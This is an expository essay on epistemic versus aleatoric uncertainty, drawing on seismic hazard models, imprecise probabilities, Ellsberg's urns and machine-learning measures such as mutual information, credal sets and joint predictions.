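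A 32-bit seed has about 4.3 billion possible values. Each value fully determines the bits, so the only uncertainty is epistemic, about which seed is correct. Each observed bit rules out about half of the remaining wrong seeds, and after 52 bits the expected number of wrong seeds left is about one millionth. An ordinary computer can do this search.

A 256-bit seed has about 10⁷⁷ possible values, too many to search. A thousand observed bits contain enough information to identify the right seed, so the exact posterior puts nearly all its probability on that seed, but nobody can compute it. The remaining uncertainty is computational, as with the distant digit of pi. The observer who believes the bits come from a fair coin is wrong, but no test with a realistic running time is likely to show it.

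Höltgen (2026), in *A Unifying Perspective on Probabilities as Model Predictions*, argues that every probability comes from a prediction method, in which someone chooses a simplified description of a situation and a rule for turning it into a number. "A fair roulette wheel" is one such description. In the 1960s, Edward Thorp and Claude Shannon built a device that predicted roulette better than that description allows, and used it successfully in casinos. Other gamblers at the table still had to treat the spins as noise. Höltgen makes the same point about the 87% risk of breast cancer that doctors gave the actor Angelina Jolie. That number presumably came from records of women with a particular genetic mutation, and doctors who grouped women differently could have given a different number.

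### How seismologists moved the noise

Earthquake engineering has the best published figures on what happens when modellers change which uncertainty they count as epistemic and which as aleatoric. The designers of a nuclear plant need to know how likely strong shaking is at one site. They use a ground-motion model, which predicts the logarithm of the shaking from factors such as the earthquake's magnitude, its distance and the type of ground. The model's standard deviation, sigma, measures the scatter of real recordings around the prediction.

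Few sites have long records of their own. Modellers have therefore traditionally pooled recordings from many places and assumed that the scatter between places equals the scatter over time at a single place, which they call the ergodic assumption. But part of the scatter repeats itself. The ground under one site may amplify the shaking in every earthquake, while the ground under another never does. Rodriguez-Marek, Rathje and colleagues, in *Application of Single-Station Sigma and Site-Response Characterization in a Probabilistic Seismic-Hazard Analysis*, split the variance into three parts:

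σ² = τ² + φ_SS² + φ_S2S²

Here τ² is the variance between earthquakes, φ_SS² is the variance that remains at a single site, and φ_S2S² is the variance between sites. For someone building at a particular site, the site's effect is a fixed number that nobody has measured yet. Rodriguez-Marek and colleagues therefore remove φ_S2S² from the aleatoric variance and treat it as epistemic.

Modelling site effects in this way cuts the aleatory variance by about 30%, according to *A Non-ergodic Effective Amplitude Ground-Motion Model for California* (2021), which draws on several earlier studies. Adding the repeatable effects of the earthquake's source and of the path the waves take cuts it by 60 to 70%. The missing variance moves to the epistemic side. Lavrentiadis, Abrahamson and colleagues (2021), in *Overview and Introduction to Development of Non-Ergodic Earthquake Ground-Motion Models*, explain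 that the total should stay about the same, because relabelling adds no information. (They would apply this check only where data are plentiful.) The split then looks roughly like this for a place with no local recordings:

| Repeatable effects in the model | Noise, share of variance | Doubt, share of variance |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 0% |
| Site | 70% | 30% |
| Source, path and site | 30–40% | 60–70% |

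Lavrentiadis and colleagues also describe a study of recordings from Taiwan in which accounting for all three effects cut the aleatory standard deviation by about 40%, and therefore the variance by about 64%, in line with the table. Path effects made the largest difference.

The benefit comes later, when someone collects local data. South Africa had no recordings of strong shaking, so Rodriguez-Marek and colleagues used wave speeds measured in 29 boreholes to estimate how the ground would respond at Thyspunt, a possible site for a nuclear plant. But they put all the remaining uncertainty about amplification near the surface back into the calculation as noise, because it is so hard to separate into the categories.

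*Framework for Aleatory Variability and Epistemic Uncertainty for the Ground‐Motion Characterization* (Liou and Abrahamson, 2024) attributes most aleatory variability in ground-motion models to physical behaviour that the model leaves out. Simple models therefore have more aleatory variability and less epistemic uncertainty than complex ones.

### Does the split survive?

If the split depends on the model, so does any decision based on the split. A US National Research Council panel raised this problem in *Treatment of Uncertainty*, a review of guidelines for earthquake hazard studies. Replacing a simple model of where earthquakes occur with a detailed model of poorly known faults would leave the mean hazard about the same but greatly increase the epistemic uncertainty. All the curves showing the epistemic spread would move, including the median. *Separation of aleatory and epistemic uncertainties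 in probabilistic assessments* reports a similar result for the probability of a leak. Treating the time until damage starts as epistemic gave the same mean as treating the growth rate as epistemic, but very different upper and lower bounds.

The patient example shows how this could go wrong in a clinic. Suppose the rule is to prescribe the drug only if the doctor is at least 80% sure that the patient's chance of responding is above 20%. The doctor who has never heard of the marker is sure that the chance is 50%, so she prescribes the drug. The doctor who knows about the marker is only 50% sure that the chance is above 20%, so she doesn't prescribe it. Both doctors give this patient the same 50% probability of responding, but the better-informed one withholds the drug.

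This is a good reason to name the model when setting a threshold for epistemic uncertainty, but a much weaker reason to give up the distinction. Once the model is named, the 0.531 bits are a definite prediction of how much a test will reveal, which a clinic can weigh against the test's price. The choice of model is also not arbitrary, because records that include the marker would show which doctor predicts better.

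There is also a mathematical limit on how far the labels can slide. If Y is the outcome, X the variables already measured and Z a new one, then

H(Y | X, Z) ≤ H(Y | X)

where each side is the average entropy of Y for someone who knows the variables after the bar. Knowing more never raises the average uncertainty, provided that the probabilities are right. A correct noise figure is therefore a ceiling on the uncertainty that better measurements would leave. Finding a marker proves that some of the noise was reducible, but failing to find one does not prove that the rest is irreducible.

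Engineers also have a practical reason to keep the categories, because without them a calculation can count the same uncertainty twice. This happens when the variance between sites stays in sigma and the analyst also adds epistemic uncertainty about the site. Liou and Abrahamson designed their framework to count each part exactly once.

The National Academies Press panel doubted that most hazard studies need a strict separation, but it accepted that current uncertainty can matter if later research might resolve it. For example, a plant owner may have to pay for expensive reinforcement if new findings raise the estimated hazard above a legal limit, but would save little if they lowered it. The ICLR post recommends keeping the terms, as long as authors say exactly what they mean by them and which task the measure is for. Bickford Smith and colleagues would go further and redefine epistemic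 uncertainty as the uncertainty that more data would remove. So the main consequence of the split being relative is that authors should name the model, the measured variables and the observer.

### Chance that no observer can remove

Quantum events are the best candidate for noise that does not depend on any of these. Quantum theory gives a probability that a radioactive atom will decay in the next hour, and according to the theory, no measurement on the atom can improve on that probability. On the textbook interpretation, nothing determines the time of decay in advance. Bell's theorem and the experiments based on it rule out most theories in which hidden local facts determine such outcomes.

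Deterministic interpretations are still possible. In Bohmian mechanics, the exact positions of particles determine what happens, but in the standard version nobody can learn those positions well enough to make better predictions than the quantum probabilities. In the many-worlds interpretation, every outcome occurs, and observers are unsure which branch they will find themselves in. Physicists therefore disagree about whether the decay is absolutely random, but they largely agree that nobody can predict it any better. For forecasting, this is nearly equivalent to absolute chance.

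This does not justify the everyday use of "irreducible". Chaos may amplify quantum events until they affect the weather or even a coin toss, but nobody has shown that they account for the scatter in drug responses or ground shaking. A physicist with a newly made isotope also still has epistemic uncertainty about its half-life.

### Replacing the categories with tests

*A Relativistic Perspective of Reliability in Machine Learning* (2026) proposes dropping the two categories and judging a forecaster by how well its probabilities work as betting prices. The prices should be coherent, meaning that no combination of bets guarantees the forecaster a loss. For example, prices are incoherent if a forecaster pays $0.60 for a bet that returns $1 if the patient responds and $0.50 for a bet that returns $1 if the patient does not, because it spends $1.10 and receives $1 either way. The prices should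 also give no steady profit to a "Sceptic", an imaginary opponent with limited information, so calibration is always relative to a class of tests.

The drug with the marker shows what "relative" means here. Höltgen calls predictions calibrated on a set of events if they add up to the number of events that occur. A forecaster who gives every patient a 50% chance of responding predicts 50 responses in any group of 100 patients. That is about right for 100 patients chosen at random, but among 100 carriers about 90 will respond. A Sceptic who can see the marker buys a bet on each carrier for $0.50, which pays $1 if the carrier responds, and gains $0.40 per bet on average, while a Sceptic who cannot see it makes no profit on average.

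The old number turns up again in these bets. If the Sceptic reinvests the winnings and always stakes the fraction that makes the money grow fastest (80% of it, at these odds), the average growth per bet, in doublings, is

0.9 × log₂ 1.8 + 0.1 × log₂ 0.2 = 0.531

This equals the mutual information between the marker and the response. In the betting version, the uncertainty that one doctor calls reducible is the advantage of a better-informed opponent. The proposal therefore preserves much of the distinction's purpose, and it requires people to specify the opponent. It also suits the pseudorandom sequence, where no Sceptic without the computing power to find the seed can reliably profit against a forecaster who says 50% every time.

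Testing against realized outcomes requires waiting for them, and a clinic about to treat its first patient has none. If earlier research has established how the marker affects the response, the doctor can calculate before the first dose that a test for the marker would provide 0.531 bits of information about the response.

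## The view that ignorance needs a set of probabilities

The doctor's figure of 0.531 bits relies on knowing that half of all patients carry the marker. If nobody had measured how common the marker is, the doctor might still enter 50% for lack of a better number and get the same result. Some statisticians, economists and philosophers see this as a flaw in relying on a single distribution over theories, because the same distribution can represent either ignorance about the theories or knowledge that they are equally likely. They would represent ignorance with a credal set, a set of probability distributions used together when the evidence does not single one out.

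### Ellsberg's urns

The economist Frank Knight made a similar distinction in *Risk, Uncertainty, and Profit* (1921), using "risk" for uncertainty that people can measure and "uncertainty" for the kind they cannot. In *Risk, Ambiguity, and the Savage Axioms*, Ellsberg (1961) described choices by reasonable people that are inconsistent with any assignment of probabilities.

*Maxmin Expected Utility with a Non-Unique Prior* (Gilboa and Schmeidler, 1986) gives a simple version. Urn A holds 50 black balls and 50 red ones. Urn B also holds 100 black and red balls, but in unknown proportions. A bet pays $100 if a ball drawn from the chosen urn has the chosen colour. Many people do not mind which colour they bet on but prefer to bet on urn A. Anyone who prefers black from A to black from B must think that black has less than a 50% chance in B. The same goes for red, so the two chances would add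 up to less than 100%.

Economists call this preference ambiguity aversion. According to Ellsberg, people who have it act as if bad outcomes were somewhat more likely than in their best estimates, though they don't expect the worst. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imprecise Probabilities* (2014) calls the pattern robust in many experimental subjects, but also cites experiments in which the pattern was rarer than people usually assume. People may also avoid urn B simply because they suspect that anyone who offers a bet on it knows something about its contents.

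Urns A and B alone do not show that a distribution over theories is inadequate. Someone who gives equal weight to every possible mixture in urn B puts black at 50%, as for urn A, but has about 0.29 bits of epistemic uncertainty about the draw, compared with none for urn A. A third urn, C, is harder to distinguish from B. Its owner picked a number from 0 to 100 in a fair lottery and put in that many black balls. Equal weights give the same distribution for both urns, even though only urn C's weights are known to be correct. Wimmer and colleagues make this objection to using a uniform distribution to represent complete ignorance.

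The stopgap also depends on how someone describes the problem. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy uses the example of ice in a cloud, where the rate at which the ice falls is inversely related to the time it stays up. Suppose the rate is between 1 and 3 units and the time is 1 divided by the rate (the numbers are invented). Spreading probability evenly over the rates gives a 50% chance that the rate is below 2. Spreading it evenly over the times, from 1/3 to 1, gives a 75% chance that the rate is below 2. Someone who knows nothing about the rate knows nothing about the time either, so neither answer is better justified. A credal set can contain both distributions. Peter Walley, who wrote an influential 1991 book on imprecise probabilities, thought it a mistake to expect reasoning to produce a most probable hypothesis when there is hardly any information.

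### Axioms for measuring ignorance

Wimmer and colleagues listed properties, or axioms, that any measure of uncertainty ought to have, and checked the entropy measures against them. For a coin, the axioms concern a belief, meaning a distribution over the coin's probability of heads. The belief might be a Bayesian posterior or the direct output of an evidential network. Sale, Hofman and colleagues (2024), a team that overlaps with the first, later checked variances against the same axioms in *Label-wise Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty Quantification*.

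| Axiom | Entropy | Variance |
|---|---|---|
| A0: No measure is negative | Holds | Holds |
| A1: Doubt is zero if one theory has all the weight | Holds | Holds |
| A2: Doubt and the total are highest for a uniform belief | Total only | Total only |
| A3: Spreading a belief out around the same average never lowers doubt or the total | Holds | Holds |
| A4: Moving a belief towards 50%, without changing its shape, never lowers noise or the total | Total only | Holds |
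| A5: Moving a belief without changing its shape leaves doubt the same | Fails | Holds |

A stricter version of A3 requires the total to rise when the belief spreads out around the same average. Neither total rises, because both depend only on the average prediction. Wimmer and colleagues also reported that mutual information breaks A3, but their example changes the average from 0.70 to 0.50, so it does not test the axiom. Sale and colleagues proved that mutual information always rises when a belief spreads out around the same average.

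The failure of A5 is genuine. An even split between a 40% and a 60% chance of heads has 0.029 bits of doubt, while an even split between 80% and 100% has 0.108, although the gap is 20 points in both. Whether this is a defect depends on what the number is for. A single tail rules out the theory that the coin always lands heads, whereas telling a 40% coin from a 60% coin takes many tosses. (The example in the original paper uses beliefs spread evenly from 0.3 to 0.7 and from 0.45 to 0.85. Their doubts are 0.039 and 0.043 bits; the paper prints the second as 0.08.)

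A2 has caused the most argument. It requires a uniform belief to have the most doubt, but the 0.279 bits of that belief fall well short of the 1 bit for an even split between "always heads" and "always tails". The total is 1 bit for both. The even split contains no noise, whereas the noise in the uniform belief is the average entropy over all the possible coins:

∫₀¹ H(p) dp = 1/(2 ln 2) ≈ 0.721 bits

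Wimmer and colleagues conclude from this ranking that mutual information measures conflict between theories better than it measures ignorance.

A Bayesian can defend the ranking as a measure of how much the next toss can reveal about the coin's bias. Under the even split, one toss reveals which of the two extreme coins it is, as Wimmer and colleagues acknowledge, but under the uniform belief it only moves the prediction from 1/2 to 2/3 and lowers the doubt to 0.197 bits. The ranking also depends on the number of tosses considered. Under the uniform belief, the mutual information between the bias and a run of tosses keeps growing with the length of the run, reaching 0.95 bits for six tosses and 1.03 for seven, while for the two extreme coins it stays at 1 bit. For runs of seven or more tosses, the doubt is therefore greater under the uniform belief, as the critics wanted.

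No small repair to the formula will satisfy A2. The uniform belief and the even split give the same average prediction, so any total that depends only on that average is the same for both. The even split contains no noise, so all of its total must be doubt. The uniform belief contains some noise, so its doubt has to be lower if noise and doubt add up to the total. Satisfying A2 therefore requires either changing how the total is defined or no longer requiring the parts to add up to it. Wimmer and colleagues are willing to drop the adding-up requirement, and suggest treating the total minus the doubt as a lower bound on the true noise. This bound would start at zero for a learner with no data and rise as the doubt disappeared.

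A2 is doubtful support for the case against single distributions. Sale and colleagues call it controversial among statisticians and decision theorists, and their own measure violates it. The example of urns B and C supports the case better, because no formula can give different values for identical distributions.

### Variances for each label

The variance measures in the table come from splitting a prediction with many classes into yes-or-no questions, one for each class or "label". Suppose two equally weighted theories give the following chances for a patient's tumour (the numbers are invented):

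| Label | Theory A | Theory B | Noise | Doubt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Melanoma | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.090 | 0 |
| Lung cancer | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.125 | 0.1225 |
| Lymphoma | 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.125 | 0.1225 |

For each label, the noise is the average of p(1 − p) and the doubt is the variance of p between the theories. Across all labels, the noise adds up to 0.34 and the doubt to 0.245. The separate rows are more useful to a hospital than these totals, because they show that more examples of melanoma would not help with this patient. Sale and colleagues found a similar pattern in a real scan, using several networks trained on scans from 1,014 people. Doubt was negligible for melanoma and high for lung cancer and lymphoma, so they suggest asking an expert to label more data for only those two classes.

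Variance gives the same ranking as entropy in the central case. For the chance of heads, the uniform belief has a doubt of 1/12 out of a total of 1/4, while the even split has a doubt of 1/4, which is the whole total. The two measures also performed similarly in the benchmark tests. Sale and colleagues trained five networks on pictures of clothing and measured how often an unfamiliar image, a handwritten digit, received a higher doubt score than a familiar one. The rate was 88.2% with variance and 89.5% with mutual information. For networks trained on photographs of animals and vehicles and shown house numbers, the rates were 76.1% and 76.0%.

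### Building a credal set from an ensemble

Shaker and Hüllermeier described a way to get a credal set from an ensemble, a group of models trained on the same task. Each of the M models usually gets a prior weight of 1/M. They instead allow any weights between 1/(δM) and δ/M that add up to 1, for a chosen δ. Each permitted set of weights is a different prior, which Bayes' rule turns into a posterior. Averaging the models' predictions with the posterior weights gives one probability for the outcome. The smallest and largest probabilities obtained this way are the lower and upper probabilities.

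Suppose that four models fit the data equally well and give an event chances of 0.1, 0.3, 0.5 and 0.9. With δ = 2, each weight must lie between 1/8 and 1/2. The upper probability comes from giving as much weight as possible to the highest predictions:

0.5 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.5 + 0.125 × 0.3 + 0.125 × 0.1 = 0.625

Favouring the lowest predictions in the same way gives a lower probability of 0.30. The width of the interval, 0.325, measures epistemic uncertainty and would be zero if all four models agreed. For a binary event, the width also equals 1 minus the sum of the lower probabilities that the event happens and that it does not, which is one way of measuring how much the evidence leaves undecided.

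Width and mutual information measure different things, as a few coins show:

| What is known about the coin | Chance of heads | Width | Mutual information (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| It is fair | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| A uniform lottery chose its bias | 0.5 | 0 | 0.279 |
| It has two heads or two tails, with equal probability | 0.5 | 0 | 1 |
| It has two heads or two tails, in unknown proportions | 0 to 1 | 1 | 0 to 1, depending on the prior |
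| Nothing | 0 to 1 | 1 | 0 to 1, depending on the prior |

The second and last rows are the coin versions of urns C and B, and their widths differ. But in the third row the width is zero even though one toss would reveal which coin it is, so a learner who looked only at widths would see no reason to toss it. Width measures ignorance of the weights and leaves out doubt between theories whose weights are known. The last two rows have the same width, so width also fails to rank complete ignorance above a choice between two extreme coins.

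In 2021, Shaker and Hüllermeier tested ensembles of ten decision trees, with δ = 2, that could decline the cases with the highest uncertainty. With a good uncertainty measure, accuracy on the remaining cases should rise as the ensemble declines more cases. For epistemic uncertainty, a generalization of width to several classes did somewhat better than mutual information. For aleatoric uncertainty, the lowest entropy of any distribution in the set did better than the average entropy. The credal and Bayesian measures of total uncertainty were practically indistinguishable, so using sets of probabilities had no practical advantage for a system that only needs to know when to abstain.

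### Deciding by the worst case

A set of probabilities gives each action a range of expected values, so choosing between actions requires a further rule. Gilboa and Schmeidler proposed maximin expected utility, which means choosing the action whose lowest expected utility across the distributions in the set is highest. If the share of black balls in urn B could be anything from 30% to 70%, a bet on either colour has at worst a 30% chance of winning. A bet on urn A has a 50% chance, so the rule reproduces the choices that no single probability could explain. Bengio's rule of rejecting any action that would be seriously harmful under a plausible theory is similar.

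The rule also makes hedging attractive. Suppose that, after the draw from urn B, a fair coin decides whether the ticket counts as a bet on black or on red. The chance of winning is exactly 50% whatever the urn contains, so under the rule the mixed bet is better than either bet alone. Standard expected utility theory does not allow this, because its independence axiom requires that mixing two options with the same third option never changes which is better. Gilboa and Schmeidler keep the axiom only for mixing with an option whose value does not depend on the uncertain event. They also assume that a mixture of two equally good options is at least as good as either. They prove that these conditions, together with more routine assumptions, hold exactly when a person follows the maximin rule for some set of distributions.

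A person's choices uniquely determine their set of probabilities, unless they are indifferent between all options. But a wide set inferred from those choices may reflect caution as much as a lack of information, so it is not a reliable measure of what the person knows.

### What the sets cost

Someone has to choose the set, and the choice can matter as much as the data. In the example with four models, δ = 1 gives a single probability of 0.45, while δ = 4 widens the interval from 0.30–0.625 to about 0.19–0.79. Shaker and Hüllermeier used δ = 2 as a default and left how to tune it for later work.

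Making the set as wide as possible does not avoid the problem, because someone who starts with every possible prior can never learn. Suppose a coin lands heads either 90% or 10% of the time, and the prior probability of the 90% theory can be anything from 0 to 1. After any number of heads, priors of 0 and 1 stay where they are, and the priors in between still fill the whole range. If the set runs only from 0.01 to 0.99, three heads in a row raise its lower end to 0.88. Walley accepted that nothing can be learned from complete ignorance and recommended sets that only come close to it. Another option is to discard any prior under which the observed data were very improbable, but this requires choosing a cut-off as well. If the cut-off is a tenth of the highest probability that any prior gave the data, three heads shrink the full range to roughly between 0.99 and 1.

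Using a set of probabilities can also leave a person unable to decide, or lead them to turn down a guaranteed profit. The philosopher Adam Elga considered two bets on a coin of unknown bias, offered one after the other. The first loses $10 on heads and wins $15 on tails, and the second wins $15 on heads and loses $10 on tails. Taking both guarantees a profit of $5. If the chance of heads could be anything from 0 to 1, each bet has a lowest expected value of −$10, so someone who applies the maximin rule to each bet separately will decline both. With any single probability, the two expected values add up to $5, so at least one of the bets has a positive expected value. A more permissive rule ranks one option above another only if it has a higher expected value under every distribution in the set, which leaves accepting and declining each bet unranked. Elga first argued that no rule for sets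 could forbid declining both bets, but later conceded that some rules do. Defenders of sets also argue that being undecided is reasonable when the evidence is this poor.

The oddest cost is that new evidence can widen an interval whatever the evidence turns out to be, which philosophers call dilation. The philosopher Roger White imagined someone taking a claim X, about which you know nothing, and writing whichever of "X" and "not X" is true on the heads side of a fair coin. The false one goes on the tails side. You cannot see which side is heads, and when the coin lands, "X" is facing up. The coin has therefore landed heads if X is true and tails if it is false, so

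P(heads | "X" is up) = P(X)

Before the toss, the probability of heads was exactly 0.5. After "X" comes up, it is anything from 0 to 1, and it would have been the same if "not X" had come up. Mutual information is better in this respect because data lower it on average, although an unlucky observation can raise it.

Defenders reply that every distribution in the set has updated correctly. The label is irrelevant only to someone who thinks X exactly 50% likely, and people with different opinions about X would reasonably disagree about the coin after seeing it. This makes dilation easier to understand, but dilation can still cost money. Suppose a ticket pays $100 if the coin has landed heads. By the maximin rule, the ticket is worth $50 to someone who has not seen the label and nothing to someone who has, so its owner should pay to avoid looking. The statistician I. J. Good showed in 1967 that,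 roughly, a person with a single probability can expect to gain from new information. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, dilation undermines that result for sets of probabilities, and Bradley and Steele have suggested a way to save part of it.

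## The view that epistemic uncertainty is what more data would remove

Mutual information and the width of a credal set both describe how much a learner's theories disagree at present. Bickford Smith and colleagues argue that people who ask about epistemic uncertainty often want to know about the future, namely how much of the uncertainty would disappear with more data. They therefore define reducible uncertainty by comparing two predictions of the same outcome:

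reducible uncertainty = entropy of the prediction now − entropy of the prediction after unlimited data

The first entropy is easy to calculate, but nobody can observe the second, so on this view mutual information is only an estimate of the difference between them.

For the factory coin, the estimate is exact. The entropy is 1 bit before any toss and would be 0.469 bits after unlimited tosses, whichever way the coin is loaded, so 0.531 bits are reducible. A harder case is the coin that is equally likely to be fair or loaded to land heads 90% of the time. The averaged prediction is a 70% chance of heads, which has an entropy of 0.881 bits.

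| What the coin really is | Entropy now | Entropy after unlimited tosses | Reducible uncertainty | Mutual information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fair | 0.881 | 1.000 | −0.119 | 0.147 |
| Loaded to 0.9 | 0.881 | 0.469 | 0.412 | 0.147 |

The mutual information is the average of the two correct figures and equals neither. If the coin is fair, the reducible uncertainty is negative, because unlimited tosses would leave the learner less sure of the next outcome than it was before.

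The proof that mutual information is an estimate follows the same lines. If unlimited data would single out one theory, the final entropy is the entropy of that theory's prediction. The learner doesn't know which theory that is but has a posterior probability for each. The average of an unknown number is the guess with the lowest expected squared error, so the best guess at the final entropy is the posterior average of the entropies of the theories' predictions. This average is the noise term in the usual formula, and subtracting it from today's entropy gives the mutual information. Statisticians call such a guess a Bayes estimator. It is the best guess according to the learner's own beliefs, which may be poor.

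The estimate is good if all the plausible theories are about equally noisy, or if there are enough data to concentrate the posterior near the truth. Bickford Smith and colleagues tested this on a fair coin and a normally distributed quantity, where they could do the Bayesian calculation exactly. They found that the estimate can be far off with little data, but the error shrinks as data accumulate. For example, if someone has a uniform belief about the bias of a fair coin, the mutual information before any tosses is 0.279 bits, when the correct figure is zero. After 1,000 tosses with 500 heads, it is about 0.0007 bits.

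### A test on handwritten digits

Neural networks can badly misestimate how much of their uncertainty is epistemic and how much is aleatoric. Bickford Smith, Foster and Rainforth (2024), in *Making Better Use of Unlabelled Data in Bayesian Active Learning*, trained networks to recognise handwritten digits, first with 10 labelled images and then with 10,000. With enough examples, a network can identify most of these digits confidently, so most of the uncertainty after 10 images must be reducible.

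Deep ensembles, dropout (which randomly switches off parts of a network) and a simple approximation to a Bayesian neural network all classed a large share of the early uncertainty as irreducible, but much of that share was gone after 10,000 images. With a fourth method, the Laplace approximation, the supposedly irreducible uncertainty rose on many test images. In their later paper, Bickford Smith and colleagues observe that calling all the early uncertainty reducible would have been more accurate than using mutual information.

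The experiment does not show how much of the error came from the small amount of data and how much from the approximations. Even an exact calculation can misjudge the noise after 10 images, as it can for a coin after a few tosses. A prior that expected clear labels would probably have done better, but it is hard to build such a prior into a large network. (Mutual information can still be useful for choosing data. In their coin and normal examples, it was a better estimate of what the next observation would reveal about the parameters than of the long-run fall in entropy.)

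### Uncertainty as expected loss

Entropy is one of many possible measures of how unsure a prediction is. In the version of their paper for ICML 2025, a leading machine-learning conference, Bickford Smith and colleagues derive the measure from a decision. They define uncertainty as the loss that a decision-maker expects from the best available action:

uncertainty = lowest value, over all actions a, of E[loss(a, z)]

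Here z is the unknown quantity, and the expectation E is taken under the decision-maker's beliefs. If the action is to estimate z and the loss is squared error, the best estimate is the mean and the uncertainty is the variance. If the action is to state probabilities and the loss is the negative log of the probability assigned to the actual outcome, the uncertainty is the entropy.

How much uncertainty is reducible can depend on the decision being made. Suppose a player loses $1 for each wrong guess about the next toss of the coin that is either fair or loaded to land heads with probability 0.9. The best guess is heads, with an expected loss of $0.30. Learning which coin it is would not reduce this loss on average, because heads is at least as good a guess as tails either way. For this player none of the uncertainty is reducible, although the mutual information is 0.147 bits. With the factory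 coin, learning the loading would cut the expected loss from $0.50 to $0.10.

How much uncertainty more data would remove also depends on which data will arrive and how the learner will use them. Bickford Smith and colleagues therefore require the user to specify a loss, a learning method and a policy for gathering data. In the drug example, testing a patient for the genetic marker would remove some of the uncertainty, but collecting other patients' records would not. The learning method can be an ordinary network with a single set of weights, even though the mutual information for such a network is always zero.

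No real learner gets unlimited data, so the authors advise estimating how much uncertainty a realistic amount of data is expected to remove. One toss of the factory coin lowers the entropy of the next prediction by 0.320 bits on average, and two tosses lower it by 0.411. In most applications the learner has to simulate the future data with its current model, and often has to approximate how it would update on them. The errors from both steps are likely to grow as the learner simulates further ahead.

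A learner can also expect little loss and be wrong. Alamri, Caprio and Brown (2026), in *Subjective Risk Decomposition*, add a term for this mismatch with reality. With the log loss, their total is

KL(average prediction, truth) + mutual information + average entropy

where KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence. Suppose a coin really lands heads 90% of the time. A learner that considers only the fair theory and a learner that considers both factory theories each predict 50%, and each has a mismatch of 0.737 bits. The first has no epistemic uncertainty to warn of the error, and the second has 0.531 bits. Calculating the mismatch requires knowing the truth, so in practice people have to test the predictions against outside data. Alamri and colleagues also derive variance, entropy and several other measures from different choices of loss, and conclude that researchers do not need axioms to choose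 between them.

### Doubt from simulated data

A learner can also represent doubt without listing any theories. Fong, Holmes and Walker (2021), in *Martingale posterior distributions*, start from the fact that someone who had seen a whole population would know its average exactly. Uncertainty about the average is therefore uncertainty about the missing observations, which a learner can simulate if it can predict the next observation.

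For the factory coin, the learner simulates a toss, updates its prediction as if the toss were real, and repeats. Over thousands of simulated tosses, the share of heads settles near 0.9 or near 0.1. Across many runs, about half end near each value, so the one-step predictions contain both theories and their weights. The mathematician Joseph Doob proved in 1949 that, under technical conditions, this procedure gives the ordinary Bayesian posterior.

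Fong and colleagues illustrate the theorem with ten observations from a normal distribution with known variance 1 and an unknown mean. Bayes' rule gives a posterior for the mean centred on 1.84, with variance 1/11. In each run, they simulated 1,000 further observations, updating after each one. The means at the end of the runs had almost the same distribution as the posterior.

They then drop the prior and the theories and start from any rule for predicting the next observation, provided that the updated predictions, averaged over the possible next observations, equal the current prediction. For the factory coin, a first head raises the prediction to 0.82 and a first tail lowers it to 0.18, and 0.5 × 0.82 + 0.5 × 0.18 = 0.5. Probability theorists call a sequence with this property a martingale, so the resulting distribution is called a "martingale posterior". Without this condition, simulated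 data could shift the learner's average prediction even though they contain no new information about the world.

The simplest such rule is to draw the next observation at random from those already seen and add it to them. Starting from seven heads and three tails, the share of heads ends at a different value in each run, with a mean of 0.7 and a variance of 0.019. The total variance of the next toss is 0.21, so 0.019 of it is doubt and 0.191 is noise. But if the first ten tosses were all heads, every simulated toss would be heads too, and the doubt would be zero. A martingale posterior is only as good as its prediction rule, and Fong and colleagues left open how it behaves when the rule is badly wrong. *Model-free Bayesian Clustering and Multimodal Posterior Summarisation* (2026) extends the method to express uncertainty about how to group data into clusters.

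### Predicting two outcomes at once

The simulation works because the learner's predictions for successive tosses depend on one another. A joint prediction, which gives probabilities for several outcomes together, shows this dependence directly. Like the follow-up questions to the Predictor, it distinguishes the two coins. The chance of two heads in a row is 0.25 for the fair coin but 0.41 for the factory coin, because the first head is evidence of which way that coin is loaded.

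*From Predictions to Decisions* (Wen, Osband and colleagues, 2021) gives an example in which this affects a recommendation. A service must suggest two of four films to a viewer who is equally likely to be either of two types. One film almost always pleases the first type and almost never the second, and another does the reverse. Each of the remaining two pleases one type 73% of the time and the other type 50%, for an average of 62%. A service that ranks the films separately will suggest the two that average 62%, and about 13% of viewers will like neither. A service that considers pairs will suggest the first two, and almost every viewer will like one of them.

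Wen and colleagues also proved that good joint predictions are enough for good decisions. Suppose a decision's reward lies between 0 and 1 and depends on a given number of outcomes. If the learner's joint prediction of those outcomes has an expected Kullback–Leibler divergence d from the exact posterior's prediction, measured with natural logarithms, then choosing the action that looks best under the learner's prediction loses at most √(2d) in expected reward. The bound is loose. With d = 0.02 the loss could be as much as 0.2, and with d = 0.5 the bound is 1, the largest loss possible. They also showed that, under technical conditions, as the number of jointly predicted outcomes grows, the error in the joint predictions approaches the error in the learner's posterior over theories.

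Single predictions can hide large differences in this respect. *The Neural Testbed* (Osband, Wen and colleagues, 2021) compares several methods on randomly generated classification problems with two-dimensional inputs, testing their predictions of one label and of ten labels together. The scores are divergences from the true probabilities, so lower is better.

| Method | One label | Ten labels |
|---|---|---|
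| Single network | 0.129 | 1.367 |
| Deep ensemble | 0.128 | 1.356 |
| Ensemble with random prior functions | 0.129 | 1.015 |
| Sampling weights from the posterior | 0.122 | 0.947 |

A random prior function is a fixed, untrained network added to each member of an ensemble so that the members' predictions stay different where data are scarce. Adding these functions made almost no difference to single predictions but improved joint predictions by about a quarter. In another task, where the learner had to find rewarding actions by trial and error, Osband and colleagues found that success was highly correlated with the quality of joint predictions but not significantly correlated with that of single predictions. The problems were deliberately simple, and sampling from the posterior took orders of magnitude more computing than the competing methods.

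### Training on pairs of answers

In 2024, a team from Google DeepMind and the University of Toronto turned joint prediction into a training method. Johnson, Tarlow and colleagues (2024), in *Experts Don't Cheat*, collect two independent answers to each question and train a network to predict both, letting it see the first answer before it predicts the second. A network that already knows the right probabilities gains nothing from the first answer. A network that does not know them can improve its second prediction by "cheating", and the amount of cheating measures what it is missing. For an answer y,

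epistemic variance = P(y) × [P(y again, having seen y) − P(y)]

This is equivalent to the earlier formula for the variance due to doubt, so it also gives 0.16 for the factory coin and zero for the fair one.

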